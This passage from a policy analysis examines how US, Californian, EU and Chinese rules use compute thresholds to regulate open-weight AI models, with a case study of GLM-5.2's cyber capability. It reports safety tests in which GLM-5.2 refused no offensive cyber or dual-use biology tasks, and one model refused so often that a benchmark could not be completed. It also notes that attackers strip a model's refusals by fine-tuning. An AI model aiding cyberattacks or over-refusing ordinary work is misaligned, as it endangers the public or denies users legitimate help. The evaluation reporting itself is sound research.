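The company in the second row could be a well-funded open-weight start-up. California would require a short report from it, while the federal bill would require a public risk framework, an annual compliance audit by an outside firm and registration with the Commerce Department. The company in the first row spends just as much on AI, but its revenue over three years is only $30 million, so the middle tier doesn't cover it. A laboratory that is funded by investors and gives its models away could remain outside that tier for years.

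Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their risk controls at least every six months.

The bill has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment much as California does, and it lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that first offers a model through an API and later publishes the weights would need a second transparency report by the time it releases them. SB 53 has no such provision for a model that is already available. The bill's rule is sensible for staged releases because the first assessment may have relied on safeguards that publication removes.

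Another provision may cause trouble for developers with restrictive licences. The bill counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it has happened. A fully open licence authorises every modification, but if a licence forbids removing safeguards, somebody who removes the model's refusals has arguably made an unauthorised one. The developer could then have to report each such version it discovers on a hosting site. The sponsors presumably had theft and sabotage in mind, but the text leaves this unclear, though a regulator could clarify it.

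The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

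An order under the bill would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A stranger running a downloaded copy of an open model probably isn't acting with them, so wouldn't have to obey. The order could make the developer take down its own download page and stop helping others distribute the model. It would be most useful before the model is first released.

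The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. It would also require the department to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers get the same capability from less compute. Those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the department could not do so.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Trahan has since changed course and, on 19 November, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). She had not released the full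 text by the end of that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but the Republican president can still veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects both parties to keep backing rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing uncertain. An open-weight developer planning for 2027 has more reason to prepare for the state laws than for the July text.

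### Other federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter rule in 2025. Their bill, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that the bill would require the tests before a model reaches the market. This timing suits open weights best of the pending proposals, because the government would see the model while the developer could still withhold it. It is also the heaviest burden for a developer that doesn't sell its model. Congress has not passed the bill.

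The Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) would promote American open models. It directs the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to their adoption, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American models. The bill supports only "qualified open models," which must come from US persons. Evans's account mentions no compute threshold and no duties for developers. The bill cleared a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026, five days after its introduction, and still needs approval from the full committee and both chambers, and the president's signature.

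### The White House decides not to test open weights

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order directed agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to decide which models it covers. Developers therefore can't use a published figure to work out whether a model is covered, as they can with the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

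The open-weights letter, dated 24 July, came the following month. Its text, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open models with open-source software, which supports most of the internet as well as systems used by the US military and federal science agencies. The comparison is persuasive about the benefits of sharing but less useful on misuse, because most users of open-source software want updates that fix flaws, while someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't want an update that restores them. The letter has no legal force, but it put much of the industry on record against a ban while the administration was still settling its testing plans.

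On 4 August, US officials told leading AI companies that the government would not safety-test open-weight models, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* leads with Chinese models but also describes an exemption for open-weight models in general. The exemption seems more likely to cover all open-weight models than only Chinese ones. Its exact terms were unclear because the administration had not released the framework and might keep it private.

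Because the programme is voluntary, the decision relieves nobody of a legal duty, but it may deprive American open developers of a useful government test before an irreversible release. The administration's choice is easier to understand for Chinese models, whose developers have little reason to give Washington their weights early. The government could still test those models on the day they are released and warn hospitals or power companies about what they can do. The Straits Times notes that the exemption was a setback for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

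The administration has also acted without a fixed threshold. Lau and colleagues recount that in June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Anthropic could comply because it had not published the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders, which would probably rule out using export controls on those grounds again.

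### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 prohibitions and 26 items that would need a licence. The controls would apply to transfers out of the country, so a Chinese company could train a covered model and sell it in China without meeting them.

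The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the restricted technologies would include weights and source code for products above certain performance thresholds. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, relays three of the tests from the South China Morning Post:

- training compute of 10^26 FLOP;
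- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place among the world's top 10 models on relevant leaderboards.

The two accounts also differ on the role of training data. In The Straits Times, the parameter and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam presents the use of such data as a separate ground for control. A model trained mostly on public web pages might therefore avoid control under the first account but not under the second.

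The Straits Times names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of this size. K3 is that large only if its inactive parameters count, so the parameter test must use total parameters. K3 would exceed the parameter threshold, though its training compute is probably below 10^26 FLOP. Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which suggests that all the leading Chinese laboratories would soon exceed the parameter threshold too. The ranking test is harder to plan for because a laboratory can't know before training whether its model will make the top 10, and a covered model could drop out months later as competitors improve.

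AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes access through APIs. A foreign customer could therefore send requests to K3 hosted in China, but installing K3 in a data centre abroad would count as an export.

Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports a ministry spokesperson's statement that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source releases. That seems to protect K3, whose weights have been online since July, but it doesn't obviously protect the next model, which isn't in the public domain until the developer publishes it. The American rule of January 2025 avoided this problem because publishing the weights took them outside the control. For new work, the Chinese ministry promises automatic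 licences in cases involving open-source development, so that exports can go ahead once the company has registered them.

If the ministry keeps that promise, the main burden on an open-weight developer would be filing paperwork and notifying the government before a release. The licensing process would also make it easier for the government to tighten the rules later. The spokesperson said the concern was misuse, including AI that writes and modifies malicious code by itself. An automatic licence would not reduce that risk unless someone examined the model before granting it.

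Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the announcement requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports they have begun but not completed. ChinaTalk lists licensing Chinese technology abroad among the activities that require registration. An open licence grants rights to anyone in the world, so publishing a covered model's weights may count. The ministry's public statements leave this unclear, so a cautious laboratory would register before publishing.

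The consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to be public as of early December 2026. The table compares the Chinese draft with the American measures.

| Measure | Number | Treatment of open weights | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological data | Same reports as closed models; separate NTIA inquiry | Revoked January 2025 |
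| Export category ECCN 4E091 | 10^26 FLOP | Excluded published weights | Commerce announced rescission in May 2025; never enforced |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; fine-tuning at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | No release at unreasonable risk; developer answerable for cheaply modified versions | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | No exemption; publication counts as deployment | In force since January 2026 |
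| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million annual revenue | No ban on release | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar frontier-model law, with its own definitions | Annual compliance audits from 2028 | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 FLOP; tiers by revenue and AI spending | No exemption; releasing weights can require a new report | Pending in the House; sponsor revising it |
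| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | 10^26 FLOP | Government testing before release | Not passed |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) | None reported | Support for American open models; study of foreign ones | Passed a House subcommittee |
| White House testing framework | Classified benchmarks | Reportedly not tested | Voluntary; terms unpublished |
| China's export-control draft | 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a top-10 ranking, possibly only with "important data" | Existing public releases outside; automatic licences promised for open-source work | Draft; interim registration in force |

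## How is a threshold chosen, and does training compute track risk?

The EU chose 10^25 FLOP to cover the largest models of 2023, while the US chose 10^26 to cover the next generation. No public evidence shows that models become dangerous at either figure. Training compute is still a useful first check because developers know it early and it roughly tracks what a model can do, but this relationship weakens as developers get more capability from each operation. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, yet it matched some leading closed models from a few months earlier on several tests.

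### Where the two numbers came from

The European Commission explained its 10^25 threshold to journalists after negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission suggested that the threshold was meant to capture the frontier models of the day. It described the figure as an initial one and said lawmakers had not considered whether it would apply to particular models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini.

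A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have applied to both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.0 Ultra with 5 × 10^25. Inflection-2 was exactly at the threshold, at 1.0 × 10^25 according to its developer. Whatever lawmakers discussed, someone involved in choosing the threshold had probably looked at estimates for models like these.

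The American threshold of 10^26 was aimed further into the future, and its reporting duty mostly covered models that did not exist yet. When President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, GPT-4 was the largest model with a public compute estimate, at about a fifth of the threshold. An Associated Press article, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, reports that the people behind such rules called them an imperfect starting point for separating the best models of the day from a more powerful next generation.

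The investor Ben Horowitz objected that a model of that size might be needed to cure cancer. His objection has some merit against California's SB 1047, which could have barred a release, but the executive order only required reports.

### Why start with compute?

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors when predicting text, a regular pattern called a scaling law. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more heavily, so their failures can do more harm. None of these links is exact. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law article, also supports the approach but acknowledges that performance sometimes jumps unexpectedly.

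Compute has practical advantages too. The company that rents out the processors can confirm how much compute a developer used without learning how the model works. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts most small developers without anyone having to inspect their accounts. A single number is also predictable. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty, although it wants lawmakers to choose the metric carefully.

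Researchers without access to a cloud company's records have to estimate a model's training compute. Epoch rates only 9 of its 33 entries at or above 10^25 FLOP as high-precision. When developers disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred compute from a model's test scores. To check this method, it took language models whose compute was known, set each one aside in turn, and estimated its compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which gives a rough idea of how closely compute and capability are related. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored like a model with 4.6 times its actual compute.

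A factor of two matters a lot near the threshold, where a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be just as capable as one at 1.6 × 10^25, but it hardly matters when a regulator wants to tell a hobby project at 10^22 from a frontier model at 10^26. Epoch also left out less efficient models when it fitted its curves, so the correlation across all models is presumably weaker.

### Objections and replies

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. One reason is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, well below the EU threshold.

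Heim and Koessler reply that algorithms improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold. They also think Hooker misdescribes the existing rules, which mostly use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. The first point is a good answer to the fear of sudden obsolescence, but only if regulators do adjust the threshold. The EU has not changed its threshold since 2023, and the FRONTIER Act would let US officials raise theirs but not lower it.

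The risk from a given amount of training compute also depends on the type of model. A video generator may take as much compute as a chatbot without helping in a cyberattack. Epoch's list includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch found no biology model above 10^25, although a specialised one could be more dangerous than any of these video generators. Heim and Koessler would leave specialised models partly to other rules. Executive Order 14110 took a similar approach by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The AI Act has no equivalent, so in Europe their approach depends on rules outside the threshold system.

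Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a question at length before answering, so some of their ability comes from compute spent during use rather than training. For this reason, Epoch did not infer training compute from test scores for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can also add a lot of capability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total compute.

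They would still count only the main run, partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times and nobody could keep re-measuring it. This is a sensible way to count compute, but it means that two models with the same official compute can differ greatly in ability. More broadly, they propose adding other measures as compute becomes a worse guide, which seems to have already happened for reasoning models.

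Finally, training compute doesn't reflect whether a developer releases a model's weights. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and good safeguards may well pose less risk than an open one trained with 5 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler leave this to the closer assessment that follows when a model crosses the threshold, when the developer and regulator can consider how it will reach users. But models below the threshold don't get that assessment. Regulators could set a lower threshold for open models, but this would cover many more small developers.

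### False alarms and misses

Any threshold will sometimes impose duties on a harmless model (a false alarm) and sometimes let a dangerous one through unexamined (a miss). Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses. Where to stop depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a given model is dangerous. Examining the model is worthwhile when

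p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, regulators should examine any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it costs 99 times as much, they should do so above 1%. (This assumes that the examination finds the danger and that someone then acts on it.)

M is usually larger for open weights because nobody can withdraw them. A miss on an open model lasts as long as people keep copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix the problem once someone notices it.

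Regulators may also be slow to learn that they have missed a risky model. The AI Act requires incident reports only for models above its threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, points out that developers of models below it and the companies that build on those models need not tell each other about serious incidents.

F can be larger for open weights too, since a university group or small firm that gives its model away can't pass compliance costs on to customers and may decide not to publish. Few volunteers are near the EU threshold today, since a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the processor prices used earlier for SB 1047. That figure falls as hardware gets cheaper, and some groups receive donated computing time.

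Raising the threshold leaves more risky models unexamined, while lowering it subjects more harmless models to examination. When both mistakes do serious harm, making examinations cheaper would help more than moving the threshold, because regulators could examine more models without driving small developers away.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

Epoch has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. It believes another 22 are below that threshold but can't confidently rule them out. To find candidates, it reviewed releases from laboratories with enough hardware, top models on benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It counted each base model once and ignored fine-tuned versions.

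Most of the 33 models are closed, but a few can be downloaded, including Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. The list stops in mid-2025 and there appears to be no later public count, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

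Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of frontier models would grow. They started from the total compute available for AI and assumed it would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

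The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. The number of new models above each threshold also rises every year. The forecast could be too low, because its data leave out many less prominent models, or too high, because the rules may discourage large releases. It also assumes that developers keep dividing their compute as they did before 2024, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than these ranges.

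The EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will also fall far below the compute used to train the largest models. In 2023, it was a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Grok-3 in 2025, it would reach about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, roughly 3,000 times the threshold. Many models above the threshold would be unremarkable by then. Better algorithms would also let developers build more capable models below it.

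So false alarms and misses both increase, and a regulator can't reduce both with a single threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that improving algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because it brings smaller developers into scope.

### GLM-5.2: low compute, high capability

GLM-5.2 shows what a miss could look like. The Beijing company Z.ai published its weights on 16 June 2026. It builds on an earlier model, GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai pre-trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives

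6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a minimum for GLM-5.2, because Z.ai has not disclosed how much training it added. The extra training would have to be almost half the size of the original run to bring the total to the EU threshold of 10^25. The largest share Heim and Koessler knew of for a language model in 2024 was about 14%, but developers have put more compute into this stage since then. GLM-5.2 is probably still below the EU threshold, and it is far below 10^26.

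SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays the findings from TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it, so the cyber comparison between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 is less solid than the headline result suggests.

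Government testers reached similar conclusions about capability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

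GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, although it often completed the early stages.

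CAISI's results also qualify SaferAI's finding on refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating one. The difference may just reflect how the testers worded the tasks.

The gap in training compute is probably much larger than the gap in ability. Anthropic hasn't published a compute figure for Opus 4.6, but Epoch's speculative estimate for the older Opus 4 is about 22 times the GLM-5 total. If Opus 4.6 used at least as much as Opus 4, two models with similar cyber scores differ more than twentyfold in training compute. This is strong evidence against relying on a 10^26 threshold alone. It is weaker evidence against the EU's system, because GLM-5.2's undisclosed training might put it over 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

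Z.ai itself judged its next model, GLM-5.3, by its capabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and brought in vetted security partners for the evaluation.

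### What other triggers would do

The table applies several possible triggers to GLM-5.2. Each row considers one trigger by itself, leaving aside the other conditions in actual laws.

| Trigger | GLM-5.2 at release | Would it apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | 6.8 × 10^24, plus undisclosed further training | Probably not |
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | As above | Almost certainly not |
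| Training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run | Largest run was at least 4.6 × 10^26, so the line is at least 4.6 × 10^25 | Almost certainly not |
| Capability within a year of the frontier | Four to seven months behind on AISI's cyber tests | Yes, for cyber |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Downloaders need not register | Unknown |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI | No |
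| More capable than any open model already published | Probably the strongest at release, according to CAISI | Yes |

A compute threshold set relative to the largest training run would keep a regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Such a threshold would also exempt most open models, whose developers tend to use far less compute than the leading closed laboratories. Developers would struggle to plan for it, because it depends on competitors' training runs, which may be secret.

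Published weights add a further difficulty, because an open model would drop out of scope as the frontier moved on while copies of it stayed as capable as ever. This is tolerable for cyberattacks if defenders are using newer and better models, but harder to accept for biological weapons, where better AI may not protect people as quickly.

Capability tests suit open models best in principle, because the developer can test the finished model and still withhold it. However, the tests come after the developer has paid for training, and the results depend on how the testers set them up. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place. An attacker would remove them, so a test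 used to decide whether a developer may publish weights should use a version without refusals.

The European Commission's research service, the JRC, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks. The safety benchmarks are less useful for open-weight models if they mainly measure refusals. They would be more informative if testers first tried to remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

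User numbers come too late to affect an open release. Regulators can learn a developer's revenue and spending earlier, but Z.ai's revenue was about a fifth of California's revenue limit in the year before it released what was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world. Revenue and spending are a poor basis for deciding which models to examine, though they are a reasonable way to decide who pays for an examination or how much paperwork to require.

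### Marginal risk over published models

Another approach is to consider how much danger a new model adds to what people can already download. If an equally capable open model is available, withholding a second one or putting duties on its developer achieves little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, applies this idea in a framework whose security commitment covers only models at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market (METR, 2025). The EU Code exempts weaker closed models by the same logic.

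Developers have begun to use similar comparisons for risk as a whole. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam as having a "Limited" effect on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Its biology tests compare Beam with 12 open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. This test is attractive to a small developer because most new open models are no better than the best existing one and would therefore pass.

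This approach is weak because the baseline rises with every release. If each new open model may be 5% more dangerous than the best one already published, the danger nearly doubles after 14 releases, even though no single developer added much. Developers can also use an early mistake to justify later ones. Once GLM-5.2's weights were online, the developer of any similarly capable model could claim that it added no danger, even though no public authority had approved GLM-5.2 before release.

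A new model can also make existing capabilities more widely available, since a smaller model with the same abilities may run on hardware that far more people own. A closed model shouldn't count towards the baseline just because its scores are similar, since its developer can still refuse requests and ban users. Regulators could limit how much each release raises the baseline for the next by fixing the baseline at a certain date and moving it only after reviewing what newer models have made possible. Developers of ordinary open models would still pass easily, while the developer of another model like GLM-5.2 would have to show what it added.

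## When does it pay a developer to stay below a threshold?

Staying below a threshold pays when the duties above it would cost a developer more than it loses by training a smaller model. This is most likely when the developer's preferred training run is only slightly over the threshold. Suppose a run at the threshold costs $15 million and compliance costs $5 million. A simple calculation then suggests that developers who would otherwise use up to about 1.9 times the threshold compute will stop at the threshold, while those with much larger plans will cross it. French employers and American banks have responded to thresholds similarly, although many of the French firms seem to have reduced only the number of employees they declared.

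### Notches and bunching

Economists call a rule a notch if a small step over a line causes a jump in cost. The EU's 10^25 threshold is a notch because a developer that exceeds it by 1% takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties. Most income taxes, by contrast, have no notches, because someone who earns one euro more than the limit of a tax band pays the higher rate only on that euro.

If many people stop just short of a notch, the result is bunching, with too many cases just below the line and too few just above it. The shortage above the line is important evidence that people are responding to the notch and not just rounding, because rounding draws cases from both sides of a number, while a notch draws them only from above.

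### A developer's options near the line

A developer planning an open model above the EU threshold has four main options:

- Train less. The developer finishes below 10^25 FLOP and keeps the open-source waivers, but gives up some capability.
- Cross and comply. It trains the model it wanted and pays for the extra duties. It also accepts the risk that it can't fully meet some of them once the weights are public.
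- Keep the weights closed. This does not remove the EU's systemic-risk duties, though it makes them easier to carry out.
- Leave the EU market. This costs little if the developer has few European customers.

A developer can't avoid the cost of the safety duties by keeping its weights closed, but the threshold can still affect whether it publishes them. Let R be the value of publication to the developer in reputation, users and paid services, and let S be what it could earn by selling closed access. Below the threshold, some paperwork is waived for open-source releases, which saves the developer W, so it publishes if R + W > S. Above the threshold, the waivers end and publication brings a legal risk, valued at L, because the developer can't fix copies that others hold. It then publishes only if R − L > S.

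Crossing the threshold therefore shifts the comparison towards closed release by W + L. W is probably small for a well-funded laboratory. L is hard to estimate until the Commission explains what it expects from developers after they publish weights. Together, W and L could change the decision of a developer that was nearly indifferent between open and closed release, but not of one whose whole business depends on open releases.

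### An illustrative cost model

A simple formula can compare training less with crossing and complying. It is illustrative and does not come from data on AI developers. Suppose a developer's profit from a training run of C operations, before compliance costs, is

profit = b ln C − cC

Here ln is the natural logarithm, b measures how much income the developer gains from more compute, and c is the price of one operation. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount of income but costs twice as much as the doubling before. Profit is highest when the income from one more operation equals its price, which happens at C = b/c.

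Let T be the threshold and x the size of the preferred run as a multiple of T. The preferred run is then xT, so b = cxT. If the developer stops at T instead, it loses b ln x in income and saves c(x − 1)T in compute. Replacing b with cxT gives

loss from stopping = cT(x ln x − x + 1)

The developer stops at the threshold if this loss is less than K, the cost of compliance. In the table, cT is $15 million, close to the earlier estimate for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and K is an assumed $5 million.

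| Preferred run | Loss from stopping at the threshold | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times the threshold | $0.07 million | Stop |
| 1.5 times | $1.6 million | Stop |
| 1.9 times | $4.8 million | Stop |
| 3 times | $19 million | Cross |
| 10 times | $210 million | Cross |

A developer loses very little by stopping at the threshold when its preferred run is only slightly larger, because the last part of that run earns barely more than it costs. Even cheap duties should therefore cause some bunching. Near the threshold, doubling the overshoot roughly quadruples the loss. With K at $1 million, developers stop at the threshold if their preferred run is up to 1.4 times that size. With K at $100 million, the limit rises to 6.5 times, so a developer planning a run ten times the threshold would still go over it.

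Crossing a threshold probably costs an open developer more than a closed one because of the legal risk after publication. If that risk doubles the cost of crossing, K, to $10 million, it would pay to stay below the threshold for preferred runs up to about 2.4 times its size, rather than 1.9 times. The American threshold of 10^26 should have a weaker effect relative to its size. A run at that threshold costs about $150 million, so $5 million in compliance costs would deter only developers whose preferred run is up to 1.3 times the threshold.

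Cheaper hardware changes which developers stay below the threshold. If the price of compute halves, the training run each developer prefers doubles in size. A developer that wanted 1.5 times the threshold now wants three times, and would lose about $10 million by staying below, so it crosses. Another that wanted 0.9 times the threshold, and had no reason to think about the rules, now wants 1.8 times and stays below. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold affects developers with smaller and smaller budgets.

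The formula assumes that compute is the only way to improve a model. If a developer can recover the lost capability in other ways, such as extra fine-tuning, it loses less by staying below the threshold, and more developers will do so.

### A game between a developer and a fine-tuner

In the cost model, the release is always open and the developer chooses how much to train. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, covers the opposite case, in which the base model already exists and its developer chooses how open to make it. The paper models two players, a "generalist" that develops the base model and a "specialist" company that fine-tunes it for a particular field.

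The threshold in this game defines openness and has nothing to do with compute. Openness, written ω, runs from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions). The law treats a model as open source if ω is at least θ. A developer below θ pays a penalty p, which could represent the cost of paperwork that open-source developers escape. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The regulator announces θ and p. The base model already has performance α0.
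2. The developer and the fine-tuner bargain over δ, which sets how they divide the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer chooses ω. More openness reduces the revenue it can collect through the bargain.
4. The fine-tuner pays to improve the model's performance to α1. Total sales revenue equals α1.

Each player's utility is its income minus its costs:

developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α1 − α0ω − hα1(1 − ω) − p, with p owed only if ω < θ

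fine-tuner: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α1 − (α1 − α0)²/ω − hα1ω

The developer's gain in reputation from openness is ε, and the cost of running the model is h per unit of performance. Opening the model costs the developer α0ω for work such as documentation and risk management, but it shifts some of the running costs to the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner benefits because a more open model is cheaper to improve.

Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the fine-tuner's decision. It keeps improving the model until a further improvement would cost more than it earns, which gives

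α1 = α0 + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − hω]/2

The developer predicts this response when it chooses ω, and both sides predict the developer's choice when they bargain. Regulation has one of three results, depending on θ, p and the quality of the base model.

Both companies gain in the first case. The paper's example is a weak base model with α0 = 0.1, h = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

| | No regulation | θ = 0.6, p = 0.05 |
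| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness, ω | About 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's bargained share, δ | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Performance after fine-tuning, α1 | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's utility | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Fine-tuner's utility | 0.048 | 0.109 |

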